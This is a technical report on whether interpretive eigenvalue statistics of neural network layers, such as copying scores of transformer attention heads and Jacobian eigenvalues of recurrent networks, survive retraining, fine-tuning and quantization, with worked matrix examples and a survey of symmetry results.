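# Do the eigenvalues of trained neural network layers stay the same across training seeds, fine-tuning and quantization?

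## What is an eigenvalue of a trained layer taken to show?

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another. Most layers do this largely by multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of these matrices are square, and a square matrix has eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches, shrinks or flips vectors that point in certain directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what computation a trained network performs, often treat eigenvalues as evidence of function. They take mostly positive eigenvalues in one part of a language model as a sign that this part copies words, and an eigenvalue close to 1 in a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time, as a sign of long memory.

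Such a reading of the eigenvalues supports a mechanistic claim, meaning a claim that part of a network performs a particular computation. The support is weaker if retraining the network always changes the eigenvalues. A training run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so a new seed gives new weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing network further on other data, which alters its weights. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, for example in 8 or 4 bits, which shifts nearly all of them slightly. Few researchers have directly measured how any of these changes affects eigenvalues.

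### Eigenvalues, eigenvectors and singular values

A number λ, possibly complex, is an eigenvalue of a square matrix M if Mx = λx for some nonzero vector x, called a right eigenvector. The same λ also has a left eigenvector, a nonzero vector y with y\*M = λy\*, where \* denotes the conjugate transpose. When M has a full set of eigenvectors, any input can be written as a weighted sum of the right eigenvectors, with weights computed from the left eigenvectors. Multiplying the input by M multiplies each weight by the corresponding eigenvalue.

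Eigenvalues alone do not show whether a matrix is normal, meaning that it commutes with its conjugate transpose. The matrix with rows (4, −2) and (3, −1) sends (1, 1) to (2, 2) and (2, 3) to itself, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 1. It is non-normal. Its two right eigenvectors are only about 11 degrees apart, and the matching left eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), point in quite different directions from the right ones. The matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) also has eigenvalues 2 and 1, but it is normal, so its left and right eigenvectors coincide, and the eigenvectors for 2 and 1 are orthogonal.

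Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors. Each is a non-negative stretch factor with separate input and output directions. Matrices of any shape have singular values, whereas only square matrices have eigenvalues. The singular values of M are about 5.46 and 0.37, so M can lengthen a vector more than fivefold although neither eigenvalue exceeds 2. For the normal matrix, the singular values are 2 and 1, the same as the eigenvalues. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to the attention heads of CLIP, a model that links images and text, and treats one set of singular vectors as a head's input directions and the other as its output directions. Eigenvectors suit the narrower question of which directions a layer preserves.

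A real matrix can also have complex eigenvalues, which always come in pairs a ± bi. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which the matrix rotates and scales vectors, in suitable coordinates. The magnitude √(a² + b²) is the scaling factor, and the angle of the complex number (its phase) is the angle of rotation.

### Attention heads as matrices

Most work that interprets the eigenvalues of language models looks at attention heads. Most of these models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows how to describe an attention head by two matrices that act on the residual stream.

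An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the residual stream at each source position by a value matrix W_V, averages the results using attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. The steps between W_V and W_O are linear, so the two combine into one OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. The attention weights come from the QK matrix, the product of the head's query and key weights, which scores pairs of positions and so determines where the head attends. Both matrices are square but of low rank. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, a head typically had 64 dimensions in a residual stream of 768, so each matrix had at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues.

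### Positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying

The 2021 paper studied transformers with at most two layers and without the MLP blocks (layers of neurons) that normally alternate with attention. In a one-layer model of this kind, a head's OV matrix affects the output only through the product W_U W_OV W_E. The embedding W_E turns a token into a vector, the OV matrix transforms it, and the unembedding W_U turns the result into logits, the scores that determine the probability of each next token. The product therefore gives, for every token the head might attend to, how much attending to it raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read, so the authors wanted a summary.

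The largest entries had already suggested that most heads devoted much of their capacity to copying, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. Copying maps a vector to a multiple of itself, so that vector is an eigenvector. If its eigenvalue λ is a positive real number, some combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. Eigenvectors usually have entries of both signs, so the combination is better pictured as two opposed sets, such as singular and plural words, each raising the logits of its own members and lowering those of the other.

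Elhage and colleagues expected a random matrix to have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, with many complex ones. Many of their trained heads had mostly positive eigenvalues instead. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were significantly copying by this measure, which agreed with their inspection of the weights by hand.

The summary statistic behind such counts is the copying score. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe it in words, and as a formula it is

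copying score = Σλᵢ / Σ|λᵢ|

The score is 1 when every nonzero eigenvalue is real and positive, and −1 when all are real and negative. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, so their imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but still count towards the magnitudes in the denominator. A pair that mostly rotates vectors, with imaginary parts much larger than its real parts, therefore pulls the score towards zero.

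"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) does not treat positive eigenvalues as proof of copying. It notes that eigenvectors need not be orthogonal, and that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits. The matrix M above is an example. Suppose its rows and columns stand for two tokens, A and B. Both eigenvalues are positive, so the copying score is exactly 1. Yet attending to B changes the logits of A and B by −2 and −1, so B lowers its own logit. This happens because the eigenvectors are not orthogonal. B is the vector (0, 1), which equals −2(1, 1) + (2, 3), and M doubles the first term but leaves the second unchanged. A symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues cannot behave this way, because all its diagonal entries are positive.

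A positive score does guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average. The eigenvalues sum to the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is the effect of one token on its own logit. This average gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones. Elhage and colleagues also considered how often a random token raises its own logit more than any other token's. That measure agreed with the eigenvalue score, but they did not think any of the candidate measures was a fully robust definition of copying.

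Behavioural tests give the eigenvalue score some independent support. Olsson and colleagues ran heads on sequences of 25 random tokens and measured how much of each head's total boost to the logits went to the token it was attending to. This measure correlated well with the eigenvalue score in small attention-only models. They judged eigenvalue analysis much more complicated in large models with MLP blocks, and defined the heads they were looking for in those models by behaviour alone. The score has therefore been checked against behaviour in a narrower range of models than it is now used in.

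The 2021 paper used the same statistic on a two-layer model to test a theory of induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. It needs a head in the previous layer that copies each token's identity one position forward. The theory predicts positive eigenvalues in both the induction head's OV circuit, which does the copying, and the part of its QK circuit that matches the current token against the shifted ones. The statistic was strongly positive in both places for all the induction heads. The paper acknowledges that this might be circular, because these heads were chosen for their strong interaction with the earlier head, but replies that a strong interaction gives no reason to expect a positive one. That seems right, though the result covers only the heads of a single trained model.

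### Different statistics under similar names

Later papers have not always computed the same statistic. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the number of positive real eigenvalues. *ReDeEP* (2024), a study of detecting hallucinations in systems that answer from retrieved documents, estimates the proportion of positive eigenvalues from the trace, on the reasoning that a positive trace suggests more positive than negative eigenvalues. These measures can give different results. A matrix with eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 has a positive trace and a copying score of 0.54, but three of its four eigenvalues are negative.

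*ReDeEP* gives saving computation as the reason for its shortcut, but that reason is weaker than it looks because the products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues note that one can therefore reorder the factors and work with a 64-by-64 matrix instead of a 50,000-by-50,000 one. Reordering can change the singular values, however. Elhage's group discovered this through a bug in their software, which applied the reordering to a norm that depends on singular values. As a result, one diagram in their paper understated how much the heads of their two-layer model interact.

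Another measure, the "copy score", does not use eigenvalues. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) attributes it to Wang and colleagues and uses a variant that passes actual residual-stream vectors through a head's OV matrix, converts the results to logits, and counts how often a given keyword appears among the top five. A head can do well on such a test whatever its eigenvalues, as long as it produces the right outputs for the inputs it receives in practice.

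### The same argument in terms of features

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, revisited the argument in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). He says the team originally relied on eigenvalues because it had no way to extract features, meaning directions in the residual stream that represent recognisable properties. With features, one can describe a copying head directly. If X is a feature that detects some property, and say(X) is the feature that makes the model produce output with that property, then a copying head maps each X to say(X).

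In a small model, the token embeddings are a rough basis for the simplest features X, and the unembeddings are a rough basis for the matching output features say(X). Multiplying the OV matrix by both isolates the block that maps the X features to the say(X) features. If the head copies tokens, that block is roughly diagonal with positive entries, and its eigenvalues are positive. An induction head's QK circuit also gives a nearly diagonal block, because a query from token X should match a key whose previous token was X.

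On this view, the positive eigenvalues are a by-product of a one-to-one pairing between two lists of features, which comes from multiplying by W_E and W_U. Without that multiplication, the eigenvalues of a raw OV matrix reflect only information that returns to the directions it came from. In Olah's account, for example, a previous-token head maps X to prev(X), a separate feature for "the previous token was X". This head transports information as faithfully as a copying head. But if the prev(X) directions are distinct from the X directions and the head does not read them back in, applying its OV matrix twice gives zero. Every eigenvalue of the matrix is then zero, even though its singular values are large.

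### A recent case: labelling heads by sign and rotation

The practice continued after feature-based methods arrived. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trained tiny transformers on a symbolic version of the indirect object identification test. In the original test, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". The symbolic version has six names, two special tokens and only 60 possible sequences, and the model must output the name that appears only once. A one-layer model with a single head split its probability about evenly between the two names in the sequence. With two heads, each of dimension 4, the model was always right.

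Adhikari then characterised the two heads by their token-to-token eigenvalues:

| Matrix | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| QK | one real eigenvalue near −5.2 and a pair near 2.3 ± 1.6i; score −0.06; "relatively neutral" | a dominant eigenvalue near −17.5; score −0.65; strong suppression |
| OV | copying, without rotation or inversion | half real and positive, half complex with negative real parts; a mix of copying and rotation with inversion |

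The paper calls its score the fraction of positive eigenvalues, but the score can be negative because it uses the copying-score formula, which divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their magnitudes. For the three eigenvalues given for the first head's QK matrix, that is −0.6 divided by 10.8, or −0.06. A score this close to zero looks like no preference, even though the complex pair scales by 2.8 and rotates by about 35 degrees, and the real eigenvalue reverses a direction and scales it by 5.2.

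Other evidence in the paper fits the labels. When Adhikari split the output into contributions, the first head's output lay closest to the sum of the two name directions and the second head's lay closest to their difference, so adding them roughly cancels the wrong name. The second head also contributes to the sum, so the fit is imperfect. The spectra come from one trained two-head model, with at most four nonzero eigenvalues per matrix, and were not repeated with other seeds. It is not known whether a second run would give a QK eigenvalue near −17.5, or even a suppressing head.

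In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) proposes a signature for each attention head that would include the eigenvalues of its QK matrix, but tested a ratio of matrix norms instead.

### Four kinds of eigenvalue statement

Some statements about eigenvalues remain true through more changes than others, so it helps to sort the statements before asking whether "the eigenvalues" stay the same.

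The magnitude of a single eigenvalue can be used to estimate how long a recurrent network remembers an input. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive. They found about 500 states per network that hardly change in the absence of input. At each one they computed the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how the next state responds to small changes in the present one. A disturbance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks to λᵏ of its size after k words, which gives a memory of |1/log|λ|| words. In their main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction lasted about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review was 175 words long. The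 left eigenvector determined which part of a word's effect the network would remember, and the right eigenvector pointed along the line of states that stored the network's judgment so far. These estimates require precise eigenvalues, since λ ≈ 0.999 gives a memory of 1,000 words and λ ≈ 0.990 gives only 100.

When an eigenvalue is interpreted by its sign or phase, its exact size matters less. Positive eigenvalues mean copying, negative ones mean subtraction, and complex ones mean rotation. But the sign alone does not determine what a head does, because the QK matrix determines where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues suggest that heads with large negative OV eigenvalues that mostly attend to the present token may delete information from the residual stream. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), which studies small models that continue number sequences,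 heads with negative eigenvalues attend to similar vectors elsewhere in the sequence and subtract those.

Some measures, such as the copying score and the trace, summarize all the eigenvalues. Individual eigenvalues can change a lot while the summary stays nearly the same.

*SETOL* (2025) builds on a theory that judges a layer's quality by the shape of its eigenvalue distribution, specifically by how slowly the density falls off. When the density is fitted with a power law, λ^(−α), an exponent α of about 2 is associated with ideal learning. In this literature, "eigenvalues" means the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix (*HTMuon*, 2026). These are the squared singular values of W, so they are never negative or complex, and results about their stability do not carry over to the eigenvalues of W itself.

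Doubling every entry of a matrix doubles all its eigenvalues, which invalidates any claim about their positions but leaves their signs, the copying score and the power-law exponent unchanged.

### Reproducibility and robustness

Reproducibility and robustness are two kinds of stability that are easy to confuse. In this report, a finding is reproducible if it appears again when another network is trained independently from a different seed. It is robust if it survives a slight change to the weights of the same network, such as rounding.

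Reproducibility across seeds and robustness to small weight changes are separate properties. Two training runs start from unrelated random weights, and their final weights generally differ greatly, entry by entry, even if the networks behave alike. A bound on how far a small weight change can move an eigenvalue therefore can't be used to predict the eigenvalues from a second seed. Likewise, agreement across seeds is no evidence of how much rounding the weights would move the eigenvalues.

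If a task rewards remembering 1,000 words, every training run might produce an eigenvalue near 0.999, which would make the finding reproducible. The finding would still not be robust if rounding the weights lowered that eigenvalue to 0.990 in each network, because the memory would drop to a tenth of its length. A finding can also be robust without being reproducible. For example, a head's copying score might stay at 0.9 after rounding, while a network trained from another seed spreads the copying over several heads with middling scores. Fine-tuning falls somewhere between retraining and rounding, since it starts from the network's own weights but can change them a lot.

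Research on other parts of networks suggests that this gap could occur in practice. Ferrando and colleagues report a comparison of GPT-2 language models trained from different random initialisations, in which only 1–5% of neurons activated on the same inputs. They also report work in which the components of known circuits kept their function after fine-tuning. These results concern neurons and circuits, so we can't infer from them how eigenvalues behave.

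## Which layers have eigenvalues that can be compared between two networks?

Many settings of a network's weights give the same output for every input, and the random starting point of a training run largely decides which of them it reaches. Researchers call a change of weights that keeps all these outputs the same a symmetry of the network. If a symmetry changes the eigenvalues of a matrix, two networks with identical outputs can have different eigenvalues, so a difference between seeds is not evidence that the networks behave differently. Only eigenvalues that no symmetry changes are worth comparing, and even those may differ between networks.

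Whether a layer's eigenvalues can be compared between two networks depends on the kind of matrix and on the activation function, the nonlinear function each neuron applies to its input. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Matrix | Eigenvalues under symmetries | Singular values under symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, hidden layer to hidden layer, tanh or GELU | change | stay the same |
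| Feedforward, hidden layer to hidden layer, ReLU | change | change |
| Recurrent, tanh | stay the same | stay the same |
| Recurrent, ReLU | stay the same | change |
| OV matrix of an attention head | same up to one positive factor | same up to one positive factor |
| QK matrix of an attention head | stay the same | stay the same |
| Query, key or value weights taken alone | none (not square) | change |

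The OV and QK entries hold for transformers with normalization layers, once the learned gains of those layers are part of the matrix.

### Hidden layers of a feedforward network

Consider a network with two hidden layers of equal width:

h₁ = φ(W₁x), h₂ = φ(Wh₁), y = W₃h₂

The activation function φ acts on each neuron separately, so the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Let the permutation matrix Q reorder the first hidden layer and P the second. The output stays the same if W₁ becomes QW₁, W₃ becomes W₃Pᵀ, and the matrix between the hidden layers changes as follows:

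W → PWQᵀ

Permutation matrices are orthogonal, so multiplying by them on either side never changes singular values. Eigenvalues are guaranteed to stay the same only under a similarity transformation, W → SWS⁻¹, which uses the same S on both sides. P and Q can differ because they permute the neurons of two different layers, so reordering the neurons can change the eigenvalues.

A network with two neurons per layer shows how reordering neurons can change a layer's eigenvalues. If W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, its eigenvalues are 1 and 1. Swapping the two neurons of the second layer gives the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The network computes what it did before, and both singular values are still 1, but the sum of the eigenvalues has dropped from 2 to 0. Anyone who took the signs of the eigenvalues as evidence of function would reach opposite conclusions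 about two networks that compute the same function. The absolute value of their product is the only property of the eigenvalues that reordering preserves. Reordering also preserves the squared singular values, which *SETOL* and related work study.

ReLU networks have another symmetry, which also affects singular values. Multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 doesn't change the network's output. Doing this to one neuron in the second layer of the example changes the singular values from 1 and 1 to 4 and 1. Phuong and Lampert proved in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries when no layer is wider than the one before it.

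### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its hidden layer back into itself:

hₜ₊₁ = φ(Ahₜ + Buₜ)

In a recurrent layer, the same neurons send and receive signals, so reordering them changes both the rows and the columns of the weight matrix A. This gives A → PAPᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. It is a similarity transformation, so the eigenvalues stay the same. Rescaling ReLU neurons gives A → DAD⁻¹, where D is diagonal, which also preserves the eigenvalues but changes the singular values. Eigenvalues are therefore better than singular values for comparing recurrent ReLU networks, while the reverse is true for feedforward tanh networks.

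The converse also holds for some recurrent networks. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag studied networks whose activation function is odd, like tanh, and meets some other mild conditions. They proved that, for almost all weights, two such networks that start from the zero state and always give the same outputs for the same inputs can differ only in the order of their neurons and in sign flips, which reverse the sign of all the weights into and out of a neuron. Their recurrent matrices are then related by A₂ = T⁻¹A₁T, so they have the same eigenvalues. In a linear system, behaviour determines the matrix only up to an arbitrary change of basis, which also preserves the eigenvalues.

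The theorem applies only when two networks behave identically, and networks trained from different seeds do not. It gives no bound on how much the eigenvalues of two networks can differ when their behaviour is nearly identical.

Comparing the Jacobian eigenvalues of two recurrent networks takes more work. Reordering the neurons turns the Jacobian J at one state into PJPᵀ at the reordered state, which has the same eigenvalues. But the Jacobian depends on the state and the input, so a researcher must first decide which state of one network corresponds to which state of the other.

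### Maps from the residual stream to itself

Elhage and colleagues observed that the residual stream of a transformer has no privileged basis, so one could rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behavior. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* for transformers with RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotating a vector doesn't change its size, so rotating before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating after it, and the next layer can undo the rotation.

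If the stream vector x becomes Rx, a matrix M that maps the stream to itself must become RMRᵀ, which undoes R on the input and reapplies it to the output. This is a similarity because the whole model shares one R. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must use the same rotation because they share one stream. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes a modified architecture with a rotation inserted into each skip connection, the path that carries the stream past a layer. Each layer can then have its own basis, so a layer's input and output bases can differ, and its eigenvalues become as arbitrary as in the feedforward case.

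The result extends to the Jacobian of an MLP block, W₂DW₁, where D is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes. The block's hidden neurons have no fixed order, but its input and output are both in the residual stream, so reordering the neurons with a permutation matrix P leaves the Jacobian unchanged: W₂Pᵀ(PDPᵀ)PW₁ = W₂DW₁. The two weight matrices have no eigenvalues of their own because they are not square.

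*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If the weights of two seeds were rotated copies of each other, their OV eigenvalues would be equal. But the paper finds the rotation in the activations and not in the weights, because different weights in an attention or MLP component can produce the same outputs. Two seeds whose activations differ by a rotation are therefore not guaranteed to have equal eigenvalues.

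### Changes of basis inside an attention head

An attention head's value weights W_V output a vector of, say, 64 numbers, which its output weights W_O take as input. The basis for this vector is arbitrary, because replacing W_V with GW_V and W_O with W_OG⁻¹, for any invertible 64-by-64 matrix G, leaves the product W_OW_V unchanged. Similarly, replacing W_Q with G⁻ᵀW_Q and W_K with GW_K leaves the QK matrix W_QᵀW_K unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) therefore treats the two products as the canonical description of a head.

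Li (2026) checked this numerically in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, a study of QK eigenvalues in seven language models. A random invertible G changed the column norms of the separate weight matrices but left the head's QK matrix and its eigenvalues unchanged to about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error in the 64-bit arithmetic Li used. The check confirms the algebra and the software, but it is not evidence that two trained heads have similar eigenvalues.

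The singular values of the separate projections, by contrast, can change with G. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared the singular values of query, key and value weights before and after fine-tuning. That is reasonable within one model, because both versions start from the same basis. Between seeds, a difference in them could come entirely from G.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states a converse theorem for attention layers as well. It covers attention without position encoding and attention with the original sinusoidal encoding, which adds a position vector to each input. The theorem applies when all the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads in a layer share a QK matrix. If two such layers give the same output for every input sequence, they have the same number of heads and differ only in head order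 and in the bases inside heads. Each head in one layer therefore has a matching head in the other with the same QK and OV matrices, and hence the same eigenvalues. Like the recurrent result, the theorem requires the outputs to be exactly equal, and it covers one attention layer rather than a whole model.

### Why QK eigenvalues are more fragile

An OV matrix turns one vector into another. A QK matrix M takes two vectors and returns a number, the score xᵢᵀMxⱼ, which makes it a bilinear form. The two kinds of object respond differently to a change of basis. If every stream vector x becomes Sx, then

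- an OV matrix becomes SMS⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues for any invertible S;
- a QK matrix becomes S⁻ᵀMS⁻¹, which in general has the same eigenvalues only if S is orthogonal, so that S⁻ᵀ = S.

The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has eigenvalues 1 ± i. If we shrink the first coordinate of the residual stream to a third of its size, an OV matrix with these entries changes to rows (1, 1/3) and (−3, 1) and keeps those eigenvalues. A QK matrix with the same entries changes to rows (9, 3) and (−3, 1), and its eigenvalues become about 7.6 and 2.4. The complex pair that seemed to indicate rotation is now two positive real numbers, although every attention score is the same as before.

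In a transformer without normalization, such stretching is a symmetry, so networks that behave identically can have raw QK matrices with different eigenvalues. Only normalization, which most analyses treat as a nuisance, makes QK eigenvalues comparable across seeds, because it rules out this symmetry. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves that dividing a vector by its length commutes with orthogonal matrices, and notes that it does not in general commute with other invertible matrices.

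The token-to-token matrices W_EᵀW_QKW_E and W_UW_OVW_E can be compared between two models that share a tokenizer. Their rows and columns correspond to tokens, so any change of basis in the residual stream cancels, and even individual entries are comparable. However, these matrices describe only what a head does with raw token embeddings, while heads in later layers mostly act on the output of earlier layers.

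The QK matrix can also change without affecting the attention weights because of softmax, the function that turns a query's scores into those weights. Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged. If all the stream vectors share a common component, a change to the QK matrix can shift the scores in this way, and it may move the eigenvalues. Bento acknowledges that his ratio of QK norms is sensitive to such shifts, but expects weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, to keep the shifts small. That is plausible, but it would not make the ratio invariant.

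### Normalization gains and the all-ones direction

After dividing by a size, real normalization layers multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. LayerNorm, the older type, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing. Both steps interfere with rotations. Gains stretch some coordinates more than others, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting the mean singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm as it stands therefore allows only rotations that preserve that direction.

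Folding these linear steps into the neighbouring weights solves this problem. Ashkboos and colleagues multiply each reading matrix by the gains of the preceding normalization and remove the mean from everything a layer writes. This leaves the network's output unchanged and turns each normalization into RMSNorm without gains, which permits any rotation.

Folding can change the eigenvalues a lot. The earlier matrix with rows (4, −2) and (3, −1) has eigenvalues 2 and 1 and a copying score of 1. If the preceding gains are 1 and 3, the folded OV matrix has rows (4, −6) and (3, −3), eigenvalues of about 0.5 ± 2.4i, and a copying score of 0.2. The folded matrices are the ones to compare, because a network could double a gain and halve the matching weights without changing its output. In a QK matrix, the gains enter on both sides, which is the kind of stretching that turned 1 ± i into two real numbers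 above.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so a LayerNorm model never uses the all-ones direction of the residual stream, and the effect of its weights on that direction is arbitrary. A head with a spare dimension could have an eigenvalue of any size in that direction without behaving differently. Li therefore projects the all-ones direction out of both sides of the QK matrix in LayerNorm models, and leaves the matrix unchanged in RMSNorm models.

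In practice, this choice often depends on the software. The *further comments* on TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, say that weights and gains never make sense as separate objects. The library folded and centred weights by default until version 3.0, which made this processing optional. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the newer loading function returns raw weights unless the user switches on a compatibility mode. Two researchers who load the same published model can therefore compute different eigenvalues for the same head.

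Folding does not remove the division by the vector's size, so the stream can be rescaled without changing the output. If a model normalizes the stream each time a layer reads from it, doubling the embeddings and everything the layers write doubles the stream, and the next normalization cancels the doubling. Every OV eigenvalue is then twice as large, so an OV eigenvalue of 3 in one network and 6 in another is no evidence of a difference. The rescaling does not change signs, phases, ratios or copying scores. QK matrices only read from the stream, so their scale is fixed.

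### Rotary position encoding

Many current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. It divides a head's query and key vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed. The score for tokens at distance Δ = i − j is

xᵢᵀW_QᵀR(Δ)W_Kxⱼ

where R(Δ) contains the rotations. A head then has a different QK matrix for every distance. In a two-dimensional toy head where W_Q and W_K are both the identity, the matrix is R(Δ) itself. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 1 at distance 0, a complex pair at most other distances, and −1 and −1 wherever the angle reaches 180 degrees. None of these is "the" spectrum of the head.

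Researchers usually take the static matrix W_QᵀW_K, which ignores the rotation. Li confirmed that it reproduces a RoPE model's scores only where a token attends to itself. Tran and colleagues note that even there, only the symmetric part of the matrix matters, because xᵀMx is the same for M and Mᵀ. The matrix can have complex eigenvalues only if it also has an antisymmetric part, so in a fully rotary head, those eigenvalues do not describe the scores even where a token attends to itself. The static matrix is less misleading in models such as Pythia, which rotate only a quarter of each head's dimensions.

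RoPE also reduces the freedom inside a head. An arbitrary G no longer cancels, because R(Δ) sits between the query and key weights. Tran and colleagues prove that only one rotation and one rescaling per coordinate pair remain. A fully rotary head with 64 dimensions therefore has 32 free angles and 32 free scale factors instead of a free 64-by-64 matrix. RoPE does not reduce the freedom on the OV side.

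Two RoPE layers with the same function still have the same static QK matrices, so their static eigenvalues can be compared. But two heads can have identical static eigenvalues and attend to different tokens, because a general G leaves the static matrix unchanged and alters the scores at other distances. For a head that attends to the previous token, the matrix at distance 1 is a more sensible choice. Any comparison should state which distance it uses.

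### Matching heads between networks

Even with the right matrix, one still has to decide which heads to compare. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is arbitrary. Head 5 of one network therefore has no particular relation to head 5 of another, and the heads of two layers with 12 heads each can be matched in about 479 million ways. Models with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, are slightly more constrained. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the heads in a group must share the same value basis, so one would have to match whole groups before matching the heads within them.

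The attention heads of two networks may not match one to one. Theus and colleagues point out that a head can be split into two heads that have the same attention pattern and each write a share of the original output. Each part has the same copying score as the original, but one network now has two heads where the other has one.

Pairing heads by how similar their eigenvalues are makes the later comparison circular. For example, if two unrelated layers each have 12 heads, with copying scores drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, randomly paired heads differ by 0.67 on average. Comparing each head with the closest-scoring head in the other layer reduces the average difference to 0.08, which looks like excellent reproducibility but comes from the matching alone.

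Two procedures that match heads by their weights have a similar but less blatant weakness, because both favour pairs with similar OV matrices, which will tend to have similar OV eigenvalues. Tran and colleagues pair heads by the distance between their QK and OV matrices, choosing the assignment with the smallest total. They tested this on small networks with four heads per layer, ranking the 24 possible orders by how smoothly the loss behaved when they interpolated between the two networks. The order their method chose ranked between second and fifth on average. In these tests, they retrained only the first attention layer and froze everything else, so both networks shared a residual stream basis. For fully independent runs, Theus and colleagues first estimate one rotation that aligns the two residual streams, then compare heads.

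Attention patterns offer a more independent criterion for matching heads, at least when comparing OV eigenvalues. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran independently trained networks on the same prompts and recorded how strongly each head attended from each token to every other token. These patterns are defined over tokens, so they can be compared without aligning the networks' bases. The researchers matched each head to the one with the most similar patterns in the same layer of the other network. When they allowed matches from any layer, similarity rose slightly, which they attributed to the larger pool of candidates. Choosing the most similar head raises the measured similarity in either case, so it should be compared with a baseline from unrelated heads matched in the same way.

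QK eigenvalues are harder to test this way because the QK matrix helps produce the attention patterns used to match heads. Comparing the distribution of copying scores across all the heads in a layer avoids matching, but it can only show that two networks contain a similar mix of heads.

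## How far can a small weight change move an eigenvalue?

Comparing a network with a slightly altered copy of itself is easier than comparing networks trained from two seeds. Both versions use the same basis, each head corresponds to the same head in the copy, and the difference between the old matrix and the new one is a known matrix E. The size of E is usually measured by its norm ‖E‖, which is its largest singular value and the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For some matrices, no eigenvalue ever moves further than ‖E‖, but for others one can move a hundred times as far, or many orders of magnitude further. The results in this section come from theorems and small calculations, so they show what could happen to a trained layer but not what actually happens.

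### A fragile matrix

The matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 2) has eigenvalues 1 and 2. If the lower-left entry changes from 0 to c, the eigenvalues become (3 ± √(1 + 400c))/2.

| Lower-left entry c | Eigenvalues | Trace | Singular values | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.30 and −0.30 | 3 | 100.02 and 0.010 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 3 and 0 | 3 | 100.02 and 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 3 | 100.02 and 0.020 | 1 |
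| −0.0025 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 100.02 and 0.0225 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 1.5 ± 0.87i | 3 | 100.02 and 0.030 | 0.87 |
| −0.1 | 1.5 ± 3.12i | 3 | 100.02 and 0.12 | 0.43 |

A change of −0.01, a ten-thousandth of the largest entry, turns two positive eigenvalues into a complex pair with a phase of 30 degrees. A change of 0.03 instead makes one eigenvalue negative. Someone inferring function from the eigenvalues would report copying in the original matrix, rotation in the second and a mix of copying and inversion in the third. Yet for any input of length 1, the outputs of the three matrices differ by at most 0.04, while the outputs themselves can be as long as 100.

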